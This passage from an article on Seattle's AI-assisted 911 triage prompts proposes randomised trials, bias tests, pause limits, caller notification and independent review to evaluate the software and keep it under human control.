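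A faster test is to have speakers with different accents and speech disabilities read the same call scripts into a copy of the software. If the words and background noise are the same, any consistent difference in prompts comes from the voices. This test would directly address the concern in the 2019 memo, though it can't show how dispatchers respond. Seattle IT says the city's framework for AI pilots already requires a comparison with the previous approach and an accuracy check that includes a bias audit.

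### Keeping some calls without suggestions

The best way to learn what effect the prompts have is to hide some of them at random, as the Copenhagen trial did with its alerts. The calls with prompts shown and those with prompts hidden then come from the same weeks, with the same staff, call load and ambulance shortages.

Suppose the software would prompt dispatchers on 4,000 calls a year, and the centre hides the prompt on 10% of them. Dispatchers transfer 50% of the 400 callers without a visible prompt and 66% of the 3,600 with one. The prompts then raise the transfer rate on these calls by 16 percentage points (95% interval about 11 to 21), a relative increase of 32%. One year of data would be enough to answer the question that Seattle's before-and-after figure leaves open.

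Harm takes more calls to measure. To detect a rise from 1.5% to 3% in the share of these callers who need urgent care but go to the nurse line, the centre needs about 1,530 calls in each group. It could therefore hide half the prompts in the first year, which gives 2,000 calls in each group, and 10% after that. The later calls would also show whether dispatchers were getting worse at judging callers without help. (As in Copenhagen, habits that carry over between calls can hide some of the long-term effect.)

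Hiding a nurse-line prompt is easy to justify while its benefit is unproven, since the caller gets the same service everyone got before December 2023. If a centre has good evidence that a cardiac-arrest alert saves lives, it shouldn't keep hiding the alert. It can still compare versions of the alert by introducing an update at different times in different centres.

### When to pause or go back

Before launch, someone should write down the limits at which the system will be paused, because every later decision will involve people who have invested in it. The next table gives example limits for a nurse-line prompt. The numbers are invented, and each centre would have to set its own.

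| Sign of trouble | Response |
|---|---|
| A death or serious injury after a wrong suggestion that the operator accepted | Review the case within a day; pause if it could happen again on the next call |
| Six or more urgent cases among accepted transfers in a month, when two is normal | Pause |
| Twice the overall error rate for one group of callers, confirmed by reviewers | Pause until the centre has found and fixed the cause |
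| Any of these soon after an update | Return to the previous version, if its record was good |
| A sudden halving or doubling of the override rate | Review 50 recordings |
| Unknown outcomes for more than 20% of accepted transfers | No extension to new kinds of call; pause if the gap lasts three months |

A limit of six urgent cases a month would cause a false alarm about once every 60 months if the true average stayed at two. If the average tripled, the centre would reach the limit after about two months. Lowering the limit to five would reveal the increase only about two weeks sooner and cause a false alarm roughly every 19 months.

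The duty supervisor should be able to pause the prompts at any hour, without the vendor's consent or proof of what went wrong. Restarting them should require the medical director's approval. Pausing a nurse-line prompt does little harm because dispatchers can use the ordinary protocol. Without a cardiac-arrest alert, however, they may miss arrests, so returning to a version that worked is usually better than switching the alert off.

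The rule about unknown outcomes is the first that would have applied to Seattle. It only prevents the centre from treating a lack of data as a good result, and doesn't require anyone to show that the software has caused harm.

### What the centre owes callers

People can avoid most products they distrust, but not the emergency line. "When you're calling 911, you're doing it because you have to," Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman. Seattle's callers were not told that AI was listening. Corti had advertised its work in the city, and Seattle IT described the prompts to the council in April 2026, but an ordinary caller would not see either.

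The department has done better with a separate Corti tool that takes notes for paramedics. According to its published assessment, crews tell patients about the transcription before it starts and don't use it if the patient objects. A 911 centre can't copy this exactly, because even a ten-second announcement would delay help for every cardiac arrest. It can put a permanent notice on its website and in its public information, and tell callers more when it transfers them: "I'm passing you to a nurse. An ambulance may take longer this way. Call back if you get worse." Only callers with apparently minor problems would have to wait for those sentences. The centre could also let them decline the transfer, which would give them some control over the consequences even though they can't refuse to have the software listen. Some would decline for no good medical reason, and the centre would have to decide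 how many extra ambulances it can send.

Callers also depend on an independent review of the system. Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires reviews of certain technologies that observe or analyse people, but the city hasn't assessed the 911 prompts under it. Jevan Hutson, a privacy lawyer at the same university, said he didn't know how the prompts could avoid a review. But a review might not have led to a council vote. Seattle IT's *Surveillance Technology Determination Report* for the last quarter of 2025 covers 69 technologies and projects. The city classed two of them as surveillance and exempted both. A privacy review also wouldn't establish whether patients get the right response, so a centre needs a public clinical evaluation too. Lombard says the department will be open about its AI use from now on, and the mayor's office is developing a public framework for AI that will also cover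 earlier approvals.

Calo argues that a person wrongly routed out of the 911 system "has a right to know how it happened". With the log, the city's answer to a caller might read: "After 31 seconds, version 6 suggested the nurse line. The dispatcher asked two more questions and transferred you after 70 seconds. The nurse ordered an ambulance 12 minutes later, and it arrived after 3 hours." The last two facts come from the contractor, so the city's contract has to require the contractor to share them. The contract can also protect later callers by requiring two practices used in some other cities: time standards for nurse-ordered ambulances and automatic upgrades when a response is running late.

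Most callers won't ask for such an account, because they don't know that software was involved. So when reviewers find that a suggestion led to a wrong transfer, the centre should contact the caller or the family without waiting to be asked.
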